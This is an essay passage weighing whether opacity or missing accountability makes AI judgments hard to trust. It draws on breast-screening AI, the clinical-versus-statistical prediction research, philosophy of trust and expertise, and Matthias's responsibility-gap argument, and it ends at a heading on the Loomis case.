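# Whether opacity or missing accountability makes AI judgments hard to trust

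## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI systems now read medical scans, score loan applications, forecast the weather and answer questions on almost any subject, but many people hesitate to act on the systems' judgments. One explanation is that AI is opaque, and people are right to be wary of a judgment when nobody can follow how the system reached it. A competing explanation is that AI lacks accountability. On this view, people trust human experts, who are often opaque too, because experts have a record of judgments that others can check, stand to lose something by being wrong, and have to answer for mistakes.

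The dispute predates AI, as the psychologist Paul Meehl was already comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas in 1954. The answer also affects what should be done. If opacity is the problem, engineers should work on systems whose reasoning people can follow. If the problem is missing accountability, explanations will not help much, and the effort should go into testing, liability rules and deciding who is responsible for the result.

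### One scan, two readers

A radiologist looks at a woman's routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and feels that something is wrong. The radiologist can't point to a lump or shadow that explains the feeling, but calls her back for more tests. An AI system gives the same image a high score, and neither the hospital nor the company that built the system can say what in the image produced it. If the radiologist and the system are right equally often, what does the patient have in the first case that she lacks in the second?

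Evidence supports the radiologist's half of this example. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 specialist readers viewed 200 mammograms for half a second each and scored them from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). Forty of the images came from women who later developed cancer but whose scans showed no visible sign of it at the time. The researchers measured how often a reader would score a randomly chosen image of this kind above a randomly chosen healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. The median reader's result was about 0.56, compared with about 0.81 for images that did contain a cancer.

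So the signal is real but faint when no abnormality is visible. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found the same weak effect, and radiologists did better than untrained viewers. In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones after a brief look, but did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. Hunches are also informative in the clinic. Women whom radiologists recalled because something felt wrong, though they could locate no cancer, went on to have 1.4 to 6.6 times the risk of large, aggressive cancers over the next three to ten years. The unexplainable hunch is an extreme case, since radiologists normally look for much longer than half a second and can usually point to the worrying spot. It is useful because it makes the human reader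 about as opaque as the machine.

AI judgments about mammograms are now in clinical use. In February, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported the first clinical use of Clairity Breast, a system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammogram alone. In September, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for a system that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the rest, according to MedTech Dive, while the usual standard in Europe is two. Some women can therefore be told their mammogram is normal when no doctor has looked at it, which puts them at risk if the system misses a cancer.

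### Opacity, and for whom

A judgment is opaque when the person relying on it cannot inspect or follow how it came about. The definition has to mention a person, since one and the same judgment can be opaque to a patient and perfectly clear to an engineer. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, separated three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*:

- Secrecy. A company or a government keeps the workings to itself, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system.
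- Lack of technical skill. The code may be open to anyone, but most people cannot read code.
- The scale and form of the model. A system that learns from data sets a very large number of internal values by itself, and the result need not break down into steps that a person would recognise. One of Burrell's examples is a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe a digit by its bars and loops, but the network does not divide the task up in that way.

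Secrecy and lack of skill make a system opaque to only some people. An auditor with a court order can get past secrecy, and a patient who cannot read code can hire someone who can. A model's scale and form make it opaque to everyone, including the people who built it, even if every line of the code is published. People use "black box" for all these kinds of opacity, which causes a lot of confusion because the remedies have little in common.

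A radiologist's judgments can be opaque to the patient in similar ways. She cannot follow an ordinary reading because she has no training, but a second radiologist could. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about this everyday dependence on experts in the 1980s. Neither she nor the radiologist can follow the hunch. In this respect it resembles the AI system's score, which neither the person relying on it nor the best-placed insider can follow.

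### The three parts of accountability

Accountability covers three things, and much of the argument about AI goes wrong by treating them as one. The first is a track record, meaning a known history of judgments that someone has checked against what turned out to be true. The second is consequences, meaning what the maker of a judgment, or whoever vouches for it, stands to lose if it is wrong. The third is responsibility for error, meaning someone's duty to answer for a wrong judgment, correct it and remedy the harm.

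A good track record, a duty to answer for mistakes, and something to lose can easily exist separately. A thermometer has an excellent track record but no responsibility for anything. A newly qualified doctor has the full legal and professional duty from the first day on the ward but almost no record. Someone who bets on a horse loses money if the horse loses, but owes nobody an explanation. A hospital may owe a patient compensation for a mistake made by a doctor who has since died, so the duty remains even though the doctor loses nothing.

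In the scan example, the AI system does best on track record. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) cites a German study of 461,818 women in which screening with Vara's AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for two radiologists without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But a radiologist was still responsible for every mammogram at the time, so these figures measure radiologists working with AI, while the new certification lets the system decide some cases by itself.

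A Norwegian study of a different commercial system comes closer to testing a machine alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that the AI scored 0.93 across 30,724 past examinations, on the same scale where guessing scores 0.5. If the AI had passed only the high-risk scans to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the AI's reading. Few individual radiologists can produce a record of that size, and the patient has almost certainly never asked her radiologist for one.

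Humans and AI systems differ most plainly in the consequences they face. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, writes about AI agents that run scientific computing jobs, but the argument also applies here. A professional knows that a bad decision may limit what they are allowed to do later, and this pressure exists before anything has gone wrong. An AI system has no career or licence to protect, so when it errs, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben reserves "accountability" for this pressure on the person who acts, and uses "liability" for the legal exposure of the firm that sells or deploys the system. This meaning of "accountability" is narrower than the umbrella sense, but it marks a real difference.

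Vara's safeguard is a good test of the idea. The company monitors detection and recall rates at each screening site, and if they drift outside set limits, the system stops reading alone there and sends the examinations back to radiologists. DeBardeleben would class this as engineering feedback, even though it looks a lot like suspending a doctor, because the prospect of a shutdown doesn't affect how the model scores the next image, while the prospect of suspension may well affect how carefully a doctor looks at it. Once imposed, the two measures protect the next patient at that site about equally well, so the difference is in their effect beforehand.

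Confidence in a physician such as a radiologist, as DeBardeleben points out, rests partly on the profession, the hospital and the law behind both, and not only on the patient's judgment of the individual. A hospital and a body of law can stand behind an AI system too. DeBardeleben grants that people hold only the firms that make and operate an autopilot to account, never the autopilot itself, but replies that a firm's liability does little good unless it leads to controls before the system acts. Inspecting the model won't settle whether anyone is actually held accountable when an AI reading is wrong, or whether there is a responsibility gap in which nobody fairly can be, because these are questions about law and institutions.

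### Relying on something and trusting it

People say that they trust their doctor and that they trust their car's brakes. Annette Baier thought these were different attitudes. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which set the terms for most later philosophy on the subject, she imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers keep buying, since they may have nowhere else to go. They rely on the shopkeeper's interest in profit and on the guards to frighten off poisoners, but according to Baier they no longer trust, because they no longer rely on other people's good will.

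Trust and reliance also fail differently. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them. Philosophers often summarise the difference by saying that trust can end in betrayal and reliance only in disappointment. Stout, in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, objects that Baier's wording was milder: the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The scan can involve any of the three. A tired radiologist who overlooks a tumour lets the patient down, while one who signs the report without opening the image betrays her. If the X-ray machine has a faulty detector, the patient is unlucky, and any resentment she feels should be directed at whoever should have serviced it.

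*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) notes wide agreement that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". Good will is an awkward candidate for that factor here, since a radiologist may read eighty scans in a morning without meeting any of the patients. The philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed commitment, which fits medicine better. On her account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have committed themselves to it and to rely on them to keep the commitment. Reliance, then, is acting on a judgment because one expects it to be right. Trust adds the expectation that the other party has taken on an obligation and deserves blame for failing to meet it.

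*Honesty and Its Limits* discusses one argument that people can trust an AI system in this fuller sense, which comes from the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. They argue that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and that an artefact that reliably meets its norms is doing what it is "obligated" to do. This is a thin kind of obligation, since a thermometer that reads two degrees high also fails its function but nobody blames it.

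Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, reaches a more generous answer by separating performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?), a distinction borrowed from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Wood argues that opacity rules out neither kind, using the example of a military targeting system whose workings nobody can see. If the system works as intended under every test condition, it has earned trust as capable and reliable. If it also holds back whenever the target is unclear or civilians are at risk, Wood would call it ethical as well, while admitting that this is an odd word for a machine. The argument is convincing for performance trust, which is close to what Baier called reliance. It is weaker for moral trust, because the credit for restraint seems to belong to the people who designed the system to hold back.

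Some of the disagreement is only about what "trust" means. DeBardeleben defines trust as willingness to delegate once someone has assessed and bounded the risk, which in Baier's terms is reliance with good safeguards. Two people can agree on every fact about a scan-reading system and still disagree about whether patients should "trust" it.

### Three problems about trust

"Why is AI hard to trust?" runs together three questions, and the patient could ask each of them about her result.

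1. Is she justified in believing it? This is a question about evidence.
2. Why does she in fact believe it, or not? This is a question for psychologists, and the answer may have little to do with the evidence. A patient may trust a poor doctor for his confident manner, or refuse an accurate machine because a friend had a bad experience with a different one.
3. What does anyone owe her? She may have a claim to reasons, to a second reading, or to compensation if the result was wrong.

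These questions can have different answers. A system's excellent record may justify believing its judgments, yet patients may still not trust it. A hospital may owe a woman an account of how it reached a decision even when the decision was correct. Opacity could therefore be the problem in one question and missing accountability in another. In much of the literature, the two sides are addressing different questions, one about evidence and the other about rights.

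Even the question of justified belief involves both opacity and track record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users have good grounds to withhold belief from a system if its training data are opaque, its track record is poor or it shows repeated bias. Opacity and track record also interact, because a patient who does not know whose scans the system was trained on cannot tell whether its track record with other women applies to her.

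### Opaque or not, answerable or not

Setting opacity against responsibility for error gives four combinations, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

| | Someone must answer for errors | Nobody must answer for errors |
|---|---|---|
| The person relying on it cannot follow it | A radiologist's hunch; a working dog with its handler | A stranger's tip on a horse |
| The person relying on it can follow it | An accountant's tax return with the working shown | An unsigned sum on a whiteboard |

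Wood uses dogs as an example. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, and the dog sometimes disobeys, yet armies and blind people rely on dogs for their safety. They do so after long training and familiarity, and with a human handler who answers for what the dog does. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers too.

An AI reading of the scan belongs in the top row. Its column depends on what the hospital, the manufacturer and the law have arranged, so it can move from the right to the left without any change to the model. Someone who thinks opacity is the problem should be more comfortable with the unsigned sum than with the radiologist's hunch, while someone who thinks accountability matters most should prefer the hunch. But the sum hardly requires trust, because anyone who can add can check it. Full transparency tends to replace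 trust with checking, which helps people who have the time and skill to check, but most patients have neither.

The table simplifies in two ways. It leaves out track record, which can vary within any of the four cells. The stranger with the racing tip, for example, may have been right every week for a year. It also treats the rows and columns as independent, though they are not entirely so. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that when a system causes harm, people must be able to trace how it reached its output before they can diagnose the fault and assign responsibility. Suppose the AI clears a mammogram and the woman turns out to have cancer. The cause might be a gap in the training images, a new X-ray machine at the clinic, or a threshold set too high. A hospital could agree in advance to compensate her whatever the cause, but if nobody can find the cause, nobody knows what to correct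 or whether the next woman's result has the same fault.

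## Why human experts are trusted without being understood (1954–2009)

In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting how a person will turn out. A clinician can study the case and form an overall impression, or a clerk can take a few facts from the file, multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, mostly with clinical psychologists as the judges, on outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

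In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgment, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference, so formulas did at least as well as experts in 94% of the studies. Formulas did much better at predicting, among other things, suicide attempts, job turnover and how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital.

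A formula like this is about as open as a judgment method can be, since anyone who has the weights can redo the sum. A clinician's overall impression is opaque to the patient and often to colleagues. Yet most clinicians went on judging cases as before, and patients went on consulting them. Proposals to replace an expert with a formula often met resistance, which psychologists later named algorithm aversion. If opacity makes people distrust a judgment, they should have come to prefer the formulas. Lending came closer to this pattern, as formulas largely replaced loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein think the decisions became faster, cheaper and fairer.

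This history is only indirect evidence about trust, because the studies measured accuracy, not whom patients trusted. The people resisting the formulas were often clinicians, who had their own standing to protect. A patient can also see that a formula gives a test score a weight of 0.3 without understanding why. Still, openness was not enough to win people over, even when the open method was also more accurate. Accountability might explain the clinicians' advantage, since a patient can sue a clinician or complain to a licensing board, but so might familiarity or a reassuring manner.

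One experiment went further and replaced clinicians with transparent formulas that imitated them. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality test profiles of 861 patients with recorded diagnoses and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out which weights on the test's 11 scales best reproduced that clinician's judgments. He then applied the resulting formula to new cases, and it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

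Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. Suppose a clinician's scores are the sum of a steady rule and random variation unrelated to the patient. The correlation between the scores and the truth is the rule's correlation with the truth multiplied by the square root of the share of variance in the scores that comes from the rule. If that share is 64%, the clinician's correlation is only 0.8 times the rule's. On balance, the parts of the clinicians' thinking that Goldberg's formulas failed to capture made their judgments less accurate.

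### Reasons that sound right

Clinicians may have kept people's confidence because they did not seem opaque. When a patient asks a doctor to explain a judgment, the doctor usually gives an answer that makes sense. But Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot directly observe what caused their own judgments, and that their explanations are closer to educated guesses.

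In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident while testing whether the smell of clothing influenced shoppers. They suggested that people may have been following a shopping habit of looking at everything before choosing.

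If people are guessing, an outsider should be able to guess just as well, and another of their studies supports this. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same thing. Both groups seem to have used a shared idea of what makes a story moving, with little added by the readers' own experience.

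Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. The stockings study is also limited because the stockings were identical, so participants had no difference in quality to report. An expert comparing things that really differ may do better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes the usual conclusion that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, arguing that this conclusion mistakes what introspection is supposed to be about.

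Nisbett and Wilson argued that people name the right cause when it is noticeable and is one that people would expect to have that effect. A radiologist who points to a lump is probably right about why she recalled the patient. But if the real cause was less obvious, such as the order in which she read the scans, she would probably still point to something on the image. Either way, her explanation is post hoc, and the patient cannot tell from how it sounds whether it is also faithful.

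The opacity explanation may still hold in a narrower form, in which people distrust a judgment unless it comes with a plausible story. That would fit the history of clinicians and formulas, but it would also mean that giving people reasons could raise their trust without making the judgment any easier to follow.

### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people are justified in trusting experts they cannot follow. He imagined a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim and perhaps never could. This person cannot judge the quality of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. According to Hardwig, the layperson can still have good reason to believe the claim, because they have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for it.

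Hardwig thought it absurd to say that people can rationally believe only what they have checked. Most of what anyone believes in a complex society would then be irrational, and the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would become. He also concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, which many readers find harder to accept. His reason was that a person who insists on thinking independently about everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and then make her own diagnosis.

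Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then shared the analysis, which narrowed over two million photographs to 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. None could have repeated the whole experiment alone, and most of the theorists who used the result lacked the skills to run it. If opacity ruled out justified belief, the physicists would not have been justified in believing their own paper.

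Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or hiding a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He noticed that these personal objections matter much more to laypeople than to other experts. A biased physicist does limited damage among physicists because they can test the argument itself, while a layperson has only the physicist's word and must rely on the physicist's honesty. On this view, opacity does not make trust unreasonable, but it makes people more dependent on whatever keeps experts honest, which may include accountability.

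Hardwig also held that the layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert knows the subject, but not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* instead treats a good reason to believe the expert as evidence for the claim. Ordinary practice seems to favour this second view, since someone who hears a reliable mechanic say the brakes are worn has learned something about the brakes. On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on how reliable the mechanic is. Hardwig thought most of his argument would hold either way, as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

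Hardwig's argument does not obviously cover hunches, however. He required the chain of deference to end with someone who has the evidence, such as a radiologist who can point to a lump on a mammogram, but a radiologist with a hunch cannot say what her evidence is.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig offered little help to a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001) addressed this problem in *Experts* by listing five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, all of which have weaknesses.

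- The experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check the technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.
- Agreement from other experts. Numbers help only if the others reached their views at least partly independently.
- Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and licences. These show that someone satisfied the people who run a field. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who in 1994 challenged the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials.
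- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. But both experts may have something to gain, and outsiders will struggle to spot a bias that a whole field shares.
- Track record. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence of all, but a novice can rarely get it. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

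Goldman uses probabilities to show why agreement among experts can add little support for a claim. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. She is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who started at even odds should become 80% confident in a claim after learning that she accepts it. If a second, equally good expert independently accepts it too, the two ratios multiply to 16, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94%. But if the second expert just repeats what the first one says, the ratio stays at four and the confidence at 80%, however many such followers there are. Real experts fall somewhere in between, because they tend to read the same journals and learn from the same teachers.

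Goldman argues that novices can check an expert's track record because a claim they can't judge at one time can become one they can judge later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anybody there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who has no idea how to repair an engine can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something, even if the novice never learns what it is. An expert with a proven record can also vouch for others, so the novice does not have to check everyone.

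Of the items on this list, only the arguments concern the expert's reasoning, and even there the novice mostly judges how well the expert performs. Responsibility for error is not on the list, which makes sense because these are reasons for belief, and a promise of compensation does not make a claim more likely to be true. Personal stakes count only as grounds for suspicion. Goldman's example is a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and who has a lot to lose by disappointing them rather than by being wrong.

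### When a hunch deserves trust

A novice who has no track record to judge an expert by can still ask whether the expert works in conditions that make it possible to become good at the task. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein identified two such conditions. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who use it well, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

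The first condition is a regular environment, with stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The second is a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They thought fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet the first, so they have no stable pattern to learn, however much they practice.

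Neither condition requires experts to know how they reach their judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme. The hunches had therefore been reasonable to trust before anyone could explain them, and the explanation was useful because it let other nurses learn the signs.

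Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His track record looked excellent because he was spreading the disease he predicted.

An expert's confidence is a poor sign that these conditions hold. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. Experts can also be skilled at only part of their job. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at sensing fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client may know the limits of that skill.

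The conditions also help explain Meehl's results. Human experts did worst against formulas where the available clues were weak, because a formula can pick up faint regularities and apply them consistently. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but appears only under particular conditions. An outsider can use those conditions to judge where skill is possible, but not whether a particular nurse has it.

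### The expert who signs

Consequences for error could supply some of the missing information. Suppose a surveyor earns a fee of 100 for certifying that a roof is sound, and loses 2,000 if it turns out not to be. If the chance that she is wrong is q, signing earns her 100 − 2,000q on average, so she can expect to gain only if q is below 5%. A buyer who knows the fee and the penalty and sees her signature can infer that she puts the chance of error below 5%, without understanding anything about roofs.

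The inference is only as good as the arrangement behind it, and fairly ordinary changes can weaken it:

| Arrangement | Average cost to her of an error | She profits from signing if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2,000 | 5% |
| Only one error in four comes to light | 500 | 20% |
| Insurance covers 90% of the loss | 200 | 50% |
| Refusing to sign costs her 300 | 2,000 | 20% |

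Even under the original terms, the signature shows what the surveyor believes, and she may be wrong about her own skill. Suppose ten surveyors would each be wrong 30% of the time about a type of roof that is hard to judge. Nine of them know this and refuse to sign. The tenth thinks she is wrong only 2% of the time, so she signs. Because of the penalty, the buyer ends up with the one surveyor who doesn't know her limits. She loses 500 per certificate on average and will presumably go out of business, but only after her first customers have bought their houses. Consequences therefore work best alongside a track record, or at least in a field that meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

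It also matters who receives the 2,000. A fine paid to a regulator and compensation paid to the buyer have the same effect on the surveyor's decision, so the buyer can infer the same amount from the certificate in either case. But compensation that covers the repair also protects the buyer when the surveyor is wrong. The surveyor then takes responsibility for the error as well as facing consequences for it, and the buyer has less need to believe the certificate.

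Kahneman and Klein offer some evidence that experts who face consequences for their mistakes tend to know the limits of their competence better. The weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists Klein had in mind tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps partly because overconfidence is personally risky for them. But these professions also have standard methods and clear feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution comes from the risk.

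### Pundits, audiences and having to answer

The accountability explanation is harder to apply to political commentators. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some fifteen years collecting long-range forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated, experienced specialists. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that these experts did no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained people who read the newspapers. They kept their audiences despite forecasting poorly, and those most in demand with the media were, if anything, more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

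If people trusted experts because of their track records, or because experts face consequences for their mistakes, these commentators should have lost their audiences. Some of the audience may not have been relying on the forecasts, since people also watch pundits for entertainment or to hear their own side argued well. Still, the case suggests that experts with a confident manner can attract trust when nobody is tracking their accuracy. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people *should* look for accountability, because the audience had no public record of hits and misses to consult.

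Accountability may not make experts' judgments any better. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on people who expect to have to justify their judgments to others. This expectation reduced bias, made no difference or made bias worse, depending on the circumstances. It was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask and cared more about how people reached the judgment than about the result.

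Tetlock summed up the research in an interview with Beck (2017) by saying that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People who know what their audience wants to hear can save effort by saying it, and people who have already taken a position tend to defend it. But people who don't know their audience's views have to think of objections from every side.

Workplace studies also suggest that accountability can fail to improve judgment. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and they sometimes favoured what would be acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) lists other studies that link accountability to flawed performance evaluations, wasted resources and more stereotyping of older people.

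These findings complicate the surveyor's case, because her penalty depends entirely on the result, while the research supports asking people about their methods. The two can be compatible, since a penalty for bad results may stop her from certifying a doubtful roof without making her better at inspecting one. To improve the inspection, her firm might tell her in advance that a knowledgeable colleague will ask how she did it.

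A doctor who has to explain a missed cancer is in a much worse position. She has already committed to a reading, and she can guess what her questioners want to hear. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that she is likely to defend the decision rather than re-examine it. Even if she tries to be honest, Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that she may name a plausible cause instead of the real one.

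## Two complaints about machine judgment (2004–2018)

Both complaints about machine judgment took shape in 2004, but separately. In a book that year, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys pointed out that nobody can follow a large computer simulation from beginning to end. Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, asked who could fairly be blamed when a machine that learns does harm. The two complaints later came up together in the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose judge had seen a computer's prediction about him that neither he nor the judge could check.

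### Too much to follow

Humphreys gave the best-known version of his definition of opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts that bear on whether its result deserves belief. In a simulation, these include the equations, the approximations and the values calculated along the way. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the idea as an inability to survey the process.

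This kind of opacity can be temporary, since a student may learn next year what she doesn't know now. Humphreys therefore added a stronger kind. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. People have short lives and limited attention. Someone who checked one calculation per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to check a billion of them, and a large simulation can involve far more.

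The word "all" makes the definition very demanding. Most people who use a pocket calculator don't know every relevant fact about how it works, so it is opaque to them, but they would be foolish to distrust it for that reason. Humphreys did not want scientists to give up simulations either. His definition describes a common condition, and showing that this condition makes belief unreasonable requires a further argument.

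Machine learning seemed to fit the stronger definition even better than simulation does. Scientists write a simulation's equations and can usually say what each line of code is for. A neural network gets its internal values from training, and even a person with unlimited time could read them all and still not know which ones mattered to a particular answer, or why. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow even for simulations, because the number of computations is only part of what makes them opaque. It is harder to say whether a network is *essentially* opaque, because people may be unable by nature to understand it, or they may just not have found a good way to describe it yet.

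Matthias also called neural networks black boxes, though this was not his main complaint. He wrote that users can test a network with examples but cannot look up what it has stored or see what is missing. In a footnote he added that people cannot look into one another's heads either, which is why societies have examinations and psychological tests.

### Harm without anyone in control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows.

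1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer settles how the machine will behave, and the instructions pass control to the user. If someone burns the house down with a candle, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
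3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, in response to surroundings its manufacturer never sees.
4. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or prevent a particular action. Often the user can't either, because the machine works too fast or has information that the user lacks.
5. So nobody has enough control, and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, costing her company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall towards the best possible figure, but this does not guarantee that nobody will be stranded. Because the system learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

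Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images at rural clinics without a senior pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms. A human expert could check every result and take responsibility for it, but the clinics need the program because they have no such expert. Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up machines like these, so society would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

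In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and drew a stricter conclusion. He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, or to blame the commander, who did not choose this one. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

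Several philosophers have since disputed the gap. Daniel Tigard denies that there is one. He argues that people have several ways of holding someone responsible, including demanding an explanation, criticising and correcting, and that these don't all stop working when a machine is involved. Peter Königs asks those who believe in the gap to explain when exactly it occurs, and why it would be so bad if it did. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that there are four gaps, which need different remedies:

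- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: the people using a system cannot explain their own actions, because they do not understand what the system contributed.
- Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who made a decision about them.
- Active responsibility: the people who build and use a system don't know, or don't care, what they ought to do to prevent harm.

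Matthias's argument is about culpability. The gaps in moral and public accountability come largely from opacity, so the complaints about opacity and missing accountability are less separate than they seemed in 2004.

The first step in Matthias's argument is the weakest. People often have to answer for risks they chose to take, even if they could not control the outcome. Suppose the cancer program wrongly alarms 50 of every 1,000 healthy patients. The clinic can't know which 50, but it knows roughly how many to expect and decides to go ahead. It would be fair to say the clinic owes each of them a prompt second test and help with the costs. Wood's dog handlers are in a similar position. The third step is also limited, because many AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, so their makers can test the exact version they sell.

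Matthias came close to accepting some of this. He allowed that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning, and that societies share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But he deliberately treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, so a doubt about who deserves blame became a doubt about who should pay. If the two are kept apart, his argument still works for blame when a machine goes wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen, but it does not show that nobody can have a duty to explain the error, correct it and compensate the victim.

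### Eric Loomis and the secret score

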